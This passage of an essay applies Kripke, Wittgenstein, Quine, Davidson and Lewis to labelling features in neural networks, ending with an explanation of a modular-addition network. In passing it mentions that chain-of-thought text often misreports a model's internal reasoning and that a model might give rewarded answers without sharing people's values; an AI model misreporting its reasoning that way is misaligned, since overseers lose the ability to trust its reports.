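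The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf does not rely on a fact about the individual. People may say that someone means addition if their answers agree often enough with the community's, and the community can correct the answers that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that Kripke endorsed neither the argument nor the solution but presented both as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Others doubt that it was Wittgenstein's. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker replied in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984) that Wittgenstein required a regular practice, but not that several people take part in it.

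### The diary

In section 243, Wittgenstein describes a language that only its speaker could understand, because its words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* distinguishes this from a diary written in code, which somebody else could in principle decipher, however obscure the code.

In section 258, Wittgenstein describes a person who writes "S" in a calendar on every day they have a certain sensation. They cannot define "S" in other words, and must rely on memory alone to judge whether today's sensation is the same one. Wittgenstein says that whatever seems right to the person will then be right, which means there is no such thing as being right here.

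Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Garrett holds in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* that the argument of section 258 cannot be cogent. *Private Language* describes a tradition of readers who deny that Wittgenstein was mainly trying to prove that a private language is impossible.

A network's activations are not private in Wittgenstein's sense, because anyone with the weights can compute them. They are more like the coded diary, so the private language argument does not apply to them directly. But the argument also requires that anything that can be right could also seem right and be wrong, and this requirement does apply to activations. If the only test of whether a direction in the ferry network is correctly active is whether the network makes it active, the direction can never be wrongly active.

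### Quus for feature labels

Kripke wrote about people, but his argument does not depend on anything specific to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that it would apply to anything said to have content, "whether it was mental or not." It would therefore apply to a direction in a network that is said to have content.

Suppose a researcher has tested the ferry network's direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) on 1,000 messages, all shorter than 57 words, and found it active only for those about late boats. The researcher labels it "delay". A message reports a "quelay" if it has fewer than 57 words and is about a late boat, or has 57 words or more and asks about a dog. The test results fit "quelay" equally well. The researcher can rule it out by testing a 60-word message, but a version that changes at 500 words would still fit. If only 20 possible messages remain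 untested, a label could cover any subset of them, so 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different labels fit every result so far.

Almost none of these labels can be described briefly in English, and researchers are right to ignore them until some result gives a reason to consider them. Published labels have failed in more ordinary ways, on inputs nobody had thought to try.

Unlike anyone who studies a person, researchers can also calculate what the network will do with a 500-word message before any passenger writes one. This helps them predict activations, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question. A 60-word complaint about a late boat might measure only 0.4 along the direction. The network has made a mistake if the direction represents delay, but not if it represents delay reported in fewer than 57 words. The weights explain the 0.4 equally well in either case, so they don't settle which of the two the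 direction represents.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, connect quus to a failure of real networks. The models they tested were almost always right on additions with up to as many digits as they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six methods from earlier research let the models handle longer additions, in some cases much longer, before accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of sums does not show that a model has learned the rule. Their results also illustrate Kripke's question, because someone could describe such a model either as adding badly or as perfectly computing a function that resembles addition only for short numbers. People call its answers to longer sums wrong because they wanted it to add.

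Interventions can show what causes a behaviour, but not whether the behaviour is correct. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a person walking quietly through a cemetery. An observer may think the person is following a rule of reverence, when they just have a sore throat. If the person starts chatting after taking a lozenge, the observer has found out why they were quiet. Similarly, subtracting the "delay" direction shows that this direction causes the network to send forms.

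### The argument in five steps

No single author gives the argument below in this form. It is a reconstruction that combines Kripke's conclusion with the way interpretability researchers describe their work:

1. To understand a network, researchers must say what its internal parts represent.
2. A part can represent something only if there is a standard of correctness, so that the part can be active when it should not be.
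3. Standards of correctness exist only in shared practices.
4. Researchers and networks share no practice concerning the networks' internal features.
5. Therefore, feature labels do not give researchers any understanding of networks.

The first premise fits how researchers work, because most explain networks in terms of features, but it may be too strong. Anyone can describe the last step of the ferry network as "the first number plus the second minus the third" without mentioning boats. On several accounts of understanding that philosophers of science defend, a person who could use that description to predict the network's decisions would already understand something about it.

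The second premise is the least controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept that whatever gives a word its meaning must determine which uses are correct. "Green", for instance, must apply to green things, and not to things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning also creates an obligation to use a word in a certain way. Kripke objected to explaining meaning by dispositions partly because dispositions concern only what people will do, and this objection is weaker if there is no such obligation.

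The fourth premise is clearly true of the ferry network, which can only return a score. It is less certain for language models, since researchers have begun teaching people concepts taken from networks and training models to describe their own activations in words.

### Two papers on language games

Two papers that appeared in English in 2026 apply Wittgenstein's idea of a language game to AI. A language game is an activity in which people use words as part of doing something else. For example, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one.

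*Asymmetric Communication* supports the third and fourth premises. It describes a conversation with a language model as a language game in which only one side applies standards. People decide whether an answer is correct and are responsible for acting on it, and an answer that nobody reads has no standing. For the third premise, the paper relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom. On his account, people represent things by taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which each person tracks what the others have committed themselves to. A system cannot acquire meaning just by building a more detailed internal model of the world, because that only gives people a more elaborate object to interpret.

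For the fourth premise, the paper argues that taking part in such a practice requires being open to challenge and sanction by others. According to the paper, no ability would put a model in that position, not even accurate reporting on its own internal states, but it leaves open whether future institutions could. Because no experiment on a model could count against the premise, it is very hard to refute, but it also cannot help a researcher decide between "delay" and "disruption".

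The paper is mostly about what models write, and it does not conclude that labels give no understanding. It accepts that people can understand that writing within their own practices. If the same is true of internal features, a label can be fully meaningful because researchers give it a meaning.

The other paper, *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024), is a translation of an article first published in French. Demichelis argues that there is no rule for applying rules, so nobody can fully state why a network calls one object a cat and another a dog. People could follow every calculation in the network and still not comprehend it. This supports something close to the third premise, because Demichelis thinks the meaning of a word exists only in its use. But he draws a milder conclusion, that researchers must give up complete explanations but can still use partial interpretations,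 for instance to find out whether a system discriminates against some group.

Demichelis also gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. He compares training to pointing at things and naming them. When people label pictures for a network or correct its answers, they show it what they mean. They may not succeed. He mentions a classifier that took snow for a sign of wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Training is still a kind of correction, but it mostly goes in one direction, and people correct only the network's answers, not the numbers in its middle layers.

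### Standards from causes and functions

Many philosophers reject the third premise because they think the natural world can provide a standard of correctness without a community to maintain it. Williams and colleagues describe looking for such a standard as the search for a theory of content, an account of what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. What a state represents might depend on what activates it, what it causes, what the system was trained on, or how the system's states relate to one another.

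The simplest theories of representation appeal to causes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives standard examples, such as smoke carrying information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. If representing is just carrying information, then a successful probe shows that a network represents something. But these theories have trouble explaining how a representation can be mistaken. Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known version, held that a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so such information can never be false. He therefore did not claim that a state carries this information every time it represents a fire. A cruder theory, on which a state represents whatever activates it, has the same trouble. The ferry network's direction is active for both late boats and cancelled crossings, so on this theory it would represent "late or cancelled"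 and be correct in both cases.

Other theories appeal to functions. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small dark pellets that an experimenter flicks past them. According to philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, natural selection preserved the frog's detector because it helped earlier frogs eat. Its function is therefore to find food, and its response to a pellet is a mistake whether or not another frog corrects it. If this is right, the third premise is false.

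Training could give a network's parts functions in a similar way. Nicholas Shea proposes that a state represents something if the information it carries helps to explain how the system performs a task, and selection or learning has made that performance stable. A network's task is easier to identify than what evolution favoured in frogs, because engineers write down the measure of error that training reduces. In the ferry network, training shaped the direction so that the network's decisions would match the clerks'. If the direction is inactive for a passenger whose boat was late, and the passenger gets no form, the direction has failed to do what training shaped it to do.

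The ferry network's standard still comes from the clerks. But when a network is trained to predict tomorrow's air pressure from today's, the weather determines whether its predictions are right. People chose the task and built the barometers, but a correct prediction would still be correct if every meteorologist disagreed with it.

Someone who accepts Kripke's argument will reply that training is finite too. Every correction that brought the network closer to predicting pressure also brought it closer to predicting pressure until 2040 and the number 5 after that. This argument seems to prove too much, since it applies to communities as well. People have only ever added finitely many numbers, and their agreement so far also fits some version of quus.

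Kripke's own solution avoids this difficulty only because it describes when a community may say that someone means addition, instead of looking for a fact that fixes what people mean. But then researchers may be equally entitled to say that a direction represents delay, as long as their practice gives them good grounds.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions that do not mention a community at all. A system's internal state represents something if four things are true:

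- The state carries information about it.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Doing so enables behaviour that relates to the thing and survives small changes in circumstances.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman illustrates these conditions with a map of Toronto. A traveller exploits the map's information about the streets when using it to find their way, but not when using it to mop up milk. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller does nothing that relates to ink. A map needs a person to read it, but Yetman applies the same reasoning to a squirrel that can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. The conditions are meant to be sufficient for representation, and they don't require that error be possible. They can therefore support the claim that a network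 represents something, but they don't determine which of its states are mistaken.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, does include error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions of information, use and misrepresentation come from this paper, which turns ideas that many philosophers accept into tests that researchers can run. Her example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose that researchers train it further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One of them suspects that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, they need to know whether BERT represents parts of speech:

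1. **Information.** The researchers train a probe to tell nouns from verbs and try it on new sentences. If the two are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each word. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information.
2. **Use.** The researchers change the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about nouns and verbs, and try to leave everything else as it was. If BERT gets worse at judging grammar, it was using the information.
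3. **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to be wrong about the property. If the probes read "waltzes" as a verb, the researchers can change the activation until they read it as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the mistake about "waltzes" probably explains why it rejected it.

Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. She also notes that a single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. The network's later layers decode it, which gives it a use of a sort. A follower of Wittgenstein could accept this and still object that the later layers never correct the earlier ones and only respond to whatever they receive, much as the diarist accepts whatever seems right.

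In Harding's tests, the researcher chooses the task BERT is judged on, and the correct answers come from people's use and study of language. "Waltzes", for example, is a noun in this sentence because of how English speakers use it and how grammarians classify words. Harding specifies the task so that she does not have to settle whether a model's states have meaning independently of people. Her tests therefore depend on a practice among researchers and on the human usage behind the task, but BERT does not have to take part in either.

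Even with a standard in place, philosophers can disagree about whether a particular error counts as misrepresentation. A representation may go wrong because something failed in the earlier layers, or because the input was unlike anything in training. Harding reports that some who favour functional theories would not call the second kind of error misrepresentation. On their view, if the clerks' records contained no cancelled crossings, the ferry network's response to one might not be a mistake.

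### Is a practice among researchers enough?

Geologists can correct one another's classifications without sharing a practice with the rocks. If this is enough for geology, it may be enough for interpretability. The conclusion could then be false even if the third and fourth premises are true. The third premise is that standards must exist in some shared practice, and the fourth is only that researchers do not share one with the network. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that a practice must include whatever its members classify.

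Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein does not clearly provide that premise. Kripke says that other people can describe Robinson Crusoe as following rules even though he is alone on his island. When they do, they take him into their community and apply their own criteria to him, and he does not have to know about it. Researchers might treat a network the same way.

Williams and colleagues give another reason to rely on researchers. They doubt there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should likewise judge a division by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what a network does. Researchers with different purposes could then use different labels for the same activations, and still reject any label that failed its tests.

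A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that rocks do not represent anything. Neither do tree rings, although they carry information. A narrow ring usually indicates a dry year, but if beetles caused it, only the scientist who inferred a drought has made a mistake. Researchers often want to say that a network itself made a mistake, for example that it represented a boat as late when the boat was on time. But agreement among researchers about which boats were late does not show that the network was trying to keep track of them.

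Clot-Goudard uses an example from Anscombe, in which she is sitting in a chair writing. Any adult from the same society can see at once what she is doing. An observer who could tell only how her movements were affecting the acoustics of the room might measure those effects accurately, and even predict the next sound, without recognising that she was writing. To recognise that, the observer would have to know about letters, lists and signatures. On this view, a researcher who knows exactly when a feature is active may be in the same position as the acoustic observer.

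The comparison assumes that there is something for the researcher to miss, as there is with Anscombe, who knows that she is writing and could say so. If the ferry network takes part in no practice, by the third premise it has no standards of its own, so a researcher who has worked out its mechanism has not overlooked any. If a network has its own standards, the same premise implies that it belongs to some practice, which researchers can try to learn about as historians learn about the monks' rules.

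Such a practice might not involve people. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that began without any language and developed a system of signals while learning from rewards. The paper holds that the signals meet the criteria for a language game, because the agents use them regularly, in a coordinated activity, with public criteria of correctness. It does not settle whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in accordance with one. *Asymmetric Communication* holds that conventions among models are not norms until people take them up. The two papers disagree about whether machines alone could satisfy the third premise. Either way, a feature differs from the signals these agents exchange, because it stays inside a single network, where no other agent normally responds to it.

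The five-step argument therefore does not establish its conclusion, even if its third and fourth premises are true. A follower of Wittgenstein could defend the weaker conclusion that feature labels are the researchers' own classifications, and that calling a network mistaken means saying it failed at a task people gave it. This does little to weaken an explanation of the ferry network, since nobody supposed that the network had its own idea of a delay. It matters more for a chatbot feature labelled "lying", because researchers would have to work out what the chatbot means by the word without assuming that it means the same as they do. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson studied this problem for human speakers.

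## Interpreting a speaker with whom you share no language

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who arrives, without an interpreter, among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Quine calls translation under these conditions radical translation.

To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. The linguist must first work out which of two common replies, "Evet" and "Yok", means yes. One method is to repeat what speakers have just volunteered, since they will probably agree with it. Eventually the linguist may find that whatever prompts a speaker to agree to "Gavagai?" would prompt an English speaker to agree to "Rabbit?", and likewise for disagreement. Quine then says the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning.

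The word "gavagai" might still apply to something other than rabbits, such as undetached parts of rabbits or brief stages of their lives. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at its current stage. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" A yes would suggest that the word refers to the whole animal, provided the linguist has translated "is the same as" correctly. But the local expression might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, and a yes would then fit "rabbit part" equally well.

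Quine concludes that two translation manuals could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is different because the choice between manuals remains open even after someone has settled on a complete theory of nature, so there is no fact that the linguist has missed. Critics find this conclusion hard to accept because it would also apply to speakers' own words, and people seem to know what they mean. Quine agreed that translation works and that translators have good practical reasons to choose "rabbit".

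### Belief and meaning together

In the 1970s, Quine's former student Donald Davidson changed the interpreter's task to constructing a theory that gives the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences would be true. For a German speaker, the theory should imply that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. But whether the speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither.

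Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as a rational person whose beliefs mostly make sense in the circumstances. If someone says "Es regnet" while standing in the rain, the interpreter assumes they have noticed the rain. Quine used a more limited version. He thought that when a translation makes people sound very silly, the translation is probably wrong.

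Charity still leaves some choices open. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that the speaker means green and is right about emeralds, or means blue and is wrong. Davidson thought either reading would work if the interpreter applied it consistently. He compared this to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which does not make anyone doubt that temperature is real.

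The same choice arises with the image classifier that took snow for a sign of wolves. Demichelis compares this case to that of Quine's linguist and says that for this classifier the word "wolf" designates snow. The cases differ in that photographs of wolves on grass and of empty snowfields can show whether the classifier responds to wolves or to snow, while no photograph can separate rabbits from their undetached parts. But the photographs cannot decide whether the classifier's "wolf" means snow and is applied correctly, or means wolves and is applied wrongly.

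### All the physical facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more to work with. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would behave in situations that never arise, and has to work out what he believes, desires and means. Quine had thought it inappropriate to look inside a speaker's head, because he was interested in the usage that a society teaches and checks, and not in one person's nerves. Lewis is not proposing a practical method either. He imagines an all-knowing interpreter in order to ask how physical facts determine facts about the mind, and proposes six principles that connect them:

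- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has had.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he and the people he usually talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of one another.
- **Generativity:** a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
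- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether he or the interpreter puts them into words.

Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy would remain. The truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what the words in them refer to, as "gavagai" shows. And if no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, for instance when a compulsive thief has confused desires, several may be equally good compromises. But Lewis refuses to believe that two interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly and still attribute different beliefs to Karl. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that a principle was missing, which makes his position almost impossible to refute. The philosopher McCarthy finds that Davidson's and Lewis's constraints allow many incompatible descriptions of even a simple language, and argues that we can choose between them with a modest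 set of further principles.

Lewis later added the principle that, other things being equal, a word refers to the more natural of the properties that fit its use, so "green" means green and not "green until some date and blue afterwards". This would help a researcher reject "quelay", which changes its meaning at 57 words, as a label for the ferry network's direction. It helps less in choosing between "delay" and "refund due", since neither is obviously more natural.

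In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says he had put the problem too individualistically, as if Karl, the person being interpreted, were the only one of his kind. The relevant kind is fairly clear for a person but less so for a network, whose kind might consist of its exact copies, other networks with the same design, or even the people whose writing it was trained on.

### From computation to beliefs and goals

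Lewis did not think of interpreting Karl as a real-life task, but researchers are beginning to face a similar task with AI systems, because they can know nearly everything about what these systems compute. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) defines the problem as working out a system's propositional attitudes from computational facts about it. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, for example the belief that it is hot outside. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the interpreter may also use relevant facts about its environment.

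Chalmers distinguishes this from identifying the concepts a system uses. A model whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

As a long-term aim, he proposes thought logging, in which one system lists another's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinitely long, because anyone who believes that it is hot arguably also believes that it is hot or snowing, that it is hot or Tuesday, and so on. The log would therefore have to be limited to active or important attitudes.

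Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by defining representation and goals broadly. A thermostat may have no beliefs, but in this broad sense it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. A system doesn't have to talk or correct its interpreter to meet this definition.

He finds no current method broad and reliable enough for thought logging. The table gives the main limits he sees in four of them.

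| Method | What researchers do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Corrupt the words "The Eiffel Tower" in the input, then restore activations one place at a time to see which bring back the answer "Paris" | Handles one chosen fact at a time. After an edit that moves the tower to Rome, the model may still not complete "Rome has a tower called" with its name |
| Probes | Train a classifier to tell from activations whether a proposition is true, such as that a key is in a chest | Researchers must already know when the proposition is true, and it is not obvious how to extend the method to goals |
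| Sparse autoencoders | Learn a long list of candidate features without choosing them in advance | Finds concepts more readily than propositions. A "sycophancy" feature may also reflect how the model behaves without being a concept it uses |
| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer | The text often misreports the model's internal reasoning or leaves parts of it out |

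Some researchers have begun to recover whole propositions from a model's activations. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a short text, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name and country the model had tied together. Together, the probes recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." Unlike Quine's linguist, who could only guess how a speaker's words combined, these researchers could look for the combination in the activations. So far, the method works only for a few kinds of fact in simple invented situations.

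One obstacle Chalmers lists is the lack of a complete theory of what gives a mental state its content. Researchers also cannot know every fact about what a system will compute, since no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Another difficulty comes from Hilary Putnam, who persuaded many philosophers that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings. People with the same internal states as ours would mean something different by "water" if they lived on a planet whose rivers contained a different liquid that looked and tasted like water. Two identical networks in different environments might likewise represent different things. Chalmers suggests that researchers include facts about the environment when they have them, and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

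Principles of human psychology may not hold for AI systems, though Chalmers expects that anything with beliefs and desires will tend to do what it believes will satisfy its desires. Some propositions may not be expressible in any human language, in which case a log of an AI system's thoughts would need new notation. He expects the project to take decades.

### Two readings of an Othello board

One of Chalmers's examples helps test whether full access to a network removes Quine's indeterminacy. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, in which two players place black and white tiles on a board. Using a probe, the researchers could detect from the network's activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile there, the network made moves better suited to a board with a white tile on e4.

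The obvious interpretation is that this pattern of activity represents a black tile on e4. Davidson gave a recipe for constructing rivals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that "Rome" could refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome if "is a city in Italy" applied to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true. The same recipe works for the Othello network, using the square to the right of e4:

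| | Plain reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Square the pattern refers to | e4 | f4 |
| What it represents about that square | It has a black tile | The square to its left has a black tile |
| When the pattern is correct | When e4 has a black tile | When e4 has a black tile |
| What it represents after the edit | e4 has a white tile | The square to the left of f4 has a white tile |

A researcher might try to refute the shifted reading by changing the tile on f4 and leaving e4 alone. The pattern stays the same, so it does not seem to be about f4. But on the shifted reading the pattern represents only what is to the left of f4, and that has not changed. Someone could shift the readings for all 64 squares in the same way, treating column a as being to the right of column h. Each pattern would then be correct in the same positions on both readings, and both would imply the same result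 for every intervention, so even unlimited access to the network cannot distinguish them.

This is the indeterminacy about parts of sentences that Lewis accepted, and it does researchers little harm. The plain reading is simpler and matches the notation that Othello players use for the same squares. Quine could agree that these are good reasons to choose it but deny that they reveal any further fact. Whether he is right makes no difference to anything a safety inspector would want to predict.

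Davidson's case of the "blue" emeralds matters more. It resembles the 60-word complaint that measured only 0.4 along the ferry network's "delay" direction. If the e4 pattern often stayed active after the tile there had turned white, full access to the network would not settle whether it was making mistakes or correctly representing something slightly different. But if this led the network to choose illegal moves, the rules of Othello would be a reason to call these cases mistakes.

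Full access to a network therefore reduces the indeterminacy but doesn't remove it. Researchers can get the evidence the linguist lacks, and use it to decide between labels that make different predictions, such as "wolf" and "snow". But access doesn't give them a standard for when an activation counts as a mistake.

### What charity takes for granted

Interpreters who rely on the principle of charity assume that the speaker resembles them in some ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which means treating the speaker's beliefs as largely consistent, and correspondence, which means treating the speaker as responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. Correspondence requires a common world, because an interpreter can match "Es regnet" to rain only if both people are in a position to notice the rain.

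Lewis also requires Karl and the interpreter to share interests, though only at a basic level. They may differ over whether they like raw eel, but the same method of learning from experience and the same basic values, applied to each person's life, should roughly produce that person's beliefs and desires.

None of these philosophers requires the interpreter and speaker to share a practice of talking, since their interpreters begin without one. In the method Lewis prefers, the interpreter works out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour before giving his language any special attention. Lewis's principle of Truthfulness assumes that Karl has people to talk to, but the interpreter need not be one of them. If such interpretation is possible, someone can understand a speaker without first sharing a practice with them. Talking with the speaker would still help, and Quine's linguist soon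 starts asking questions.

A language model puts researchers in nearly the opposite position. The linguist and the local speaker have rabbits, weather and hunger in common but no words. Researchers and a model trained on text have English in common from the start, through inherited usage, and it is less clear what else they share:

- **World:** Text gives a model indirect contact with the world, since people often write about rain because it has rained. Chalmers finds it hard to say whether a pure language model's attitudes are about words or also about the world, but thinks it can represent at least the structure of things outside language. Models that also process images have a more direct connection.
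- **Interests:** The initial goal in training is to predict the next word, and later training often rewards true answers. Chalmers thinks this could produce beliefs that are mostly true. It is weaker evidence that a model shares people's values, because a system could give the answers people reward for many reasons.

A shared language can also make the principle of charity less reliable. If a stranger says "Es regnet" only when it is raining, that is evidence about what they believe. But when a model writes that rain is wet, this may be evidence only that it learned how people write about rain. Charity also applies to a whole agent, so it does not tell a researcher which internal feature to label "lying".

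*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems can use the same words without having the same concepts. The paper also gives examples of this between people. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton both use the word "motion", but Aristotle's physics explains changes of quality and Newton's explains the paths of projectiles. A young child who watches someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one may think there is now more juice. The child and an adult would then struggle to agree on a fair share, because the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume.

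Rane and colleagues use "gavagai" to argue that joining in a language game does not guarantee access to the other participants' concepts. They think people understand one another because they have similar sensory and social experiences and adjust their concepts as they talk. They want researchers to give AI systems similar experiences and the ability to adjust their concepts in conversation, so that people can talk to these systems as well as they talk to each other.

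Quine's argument, if it works at all, applies just as much to two neighbours who have talked every day for years, so it does not support this contrast between people and machines. The juice example supports a more ordinary claim, that shared words can hide differences which further tests would reveal. An adult can discover the child's mistake by pouring the juice back. Conversation is a good way to find such differences, but researchers can also look for them by testing a network on inputs to which only one of two concepts applies.

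### Separate meanings or a whole system

When researchers label a feature, they assume they can say what one part of a network represents without describing all the others. Quine doubted that scientific statements could be tested in isolation, because we can keep almost any statement by adjusting others, much as the translator of "gavagai" adjusted the translation of "is the same as". Holists about meaning hold that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to many or all of the other expressions in its language. Atomists hold that each meaningful unit could have its meaning whatever the others meant. Another possibility is that word meanings are built from simpler ones, as "bachelor" might combine "unmarried" and "man".

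Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks which of these pictures fits how language models work, without assuming that the same one fits human language. Word2vec, an early and much smaller model, represents each word with a list of about 300 numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The individual numbers have no recognisable meaning, so only a word's closeness to other words seems to matter, which looks like holism.

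Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that holists cannot say what it is for two meanings to be similar. Two words may be close together in one model and far apart in another, and nothing seems to determine which model to use. Grindrod and two co-authors replied that researchers can compare a word's nearest neighbours in each model. Two models represent "king" similarly to the extent that the same words are closest to it in both, even if one model uses 300 numbers to represent each word and the other uses 3,000.

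Sparse autoencoders seem to support the idea that meanings are composed of simpler ones. If an activation is a sum of features, perhaps the meaning of "king" is a sum of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In reply, Grindrod imagines someone printing every English word on its own sheet of paper, cutting each sheet into ten strips, and finding that the same strip helps to make up many words. The strips would be real parts of the printed words but not parts of their meanings. An autoencoder's features are better candidates for parts of meaning because people can often interpret them, but that still has to be checked case by case.

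Few of the actual features Grindrod looks at resemble basic meanings. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four features account for nearly all of one small model's activation at the word "growing". One is for forms of "grow", and the others are for words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The feature for "grow" already supplies most of the meaning of "growing", so the four features hardly break that meaning into simpler parts.

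Larger autoencoders can make the problem worse. They may learn millions of features, far more than there are words, and training rewards them for using as few as possible at once. An autoencoder with a feature for the name "Lily" may therefore learn another for women's names other than Lily. A larger one may have a single feature for "blue square" in place of separate features for "blue" and "square". Grindrod says the resulting list is closer to atomism, because each entry has its own label and the list shows little about how the entries are related.

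Grindrod concludes that features are further meaningful units like words, with near and distant neighbours of their own, rather than components of words' meanings. This is compatible with holism if features can be counted, since a network of similarities needs separate points. But a feature is a direction, and between any two directions there are infinitely many others. Grindrod replies that people would not expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". This reply is the weakest part of the argument, because people's intuitions about their own concepts are poor evidence of what a network represents. Researchers could test for such a feature by shifting activations along the halfway direction and seeing whether the output changes consistently.

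If Grindrod is right, "delay" only partly describes the ferry network's direction, and researchers should also report how that direction relates to other features. Even a complete map of these relations would not let researchers choose between the plain and shifted readings of the Othello network, because both readings concern the same activations and so give each pattern the same neighbours. To connect a pattern to e4 rather than f4, researchers need something besides its relations to other patterns, such as the notation people use to record their games.

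## A small network explained completely: modular addition

The best evidence that people can understand a network without communicating with it comes from small networks that do arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such network does modular addition, down to most of its individual neurons.

### The task

The network does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. If a sum is 113 or more, you subtract 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add.

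Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design used in language models. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so before training, the symbol for 55 is no more related to the one for 56 than to the one for 3. They trained it on 30% of the questions, with their answers. Beckmann and Queloz point out that nobody gave it the rules of addition or the definition of "modulo".

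The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions left out of training. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. It suggests that the network memorised answers first and developed a general method later.

### The algorithm

Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 arranged around a circle. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency k. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next is a turn through the angle w = 2πk/113, so the number a sits at the angle wa. The cosine and sine of that angle are the point's two coordinates. The network then does the following:

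1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the two numbers a and b.
2. It combines them into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up these cosines over all its frequencies to give c a score. The answer with the highest score wins.

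The network never has to subtract 113, because numbers that differ by 113 are a whole number of turns apart on every circle. For example, 126 and 13 are at the same point.

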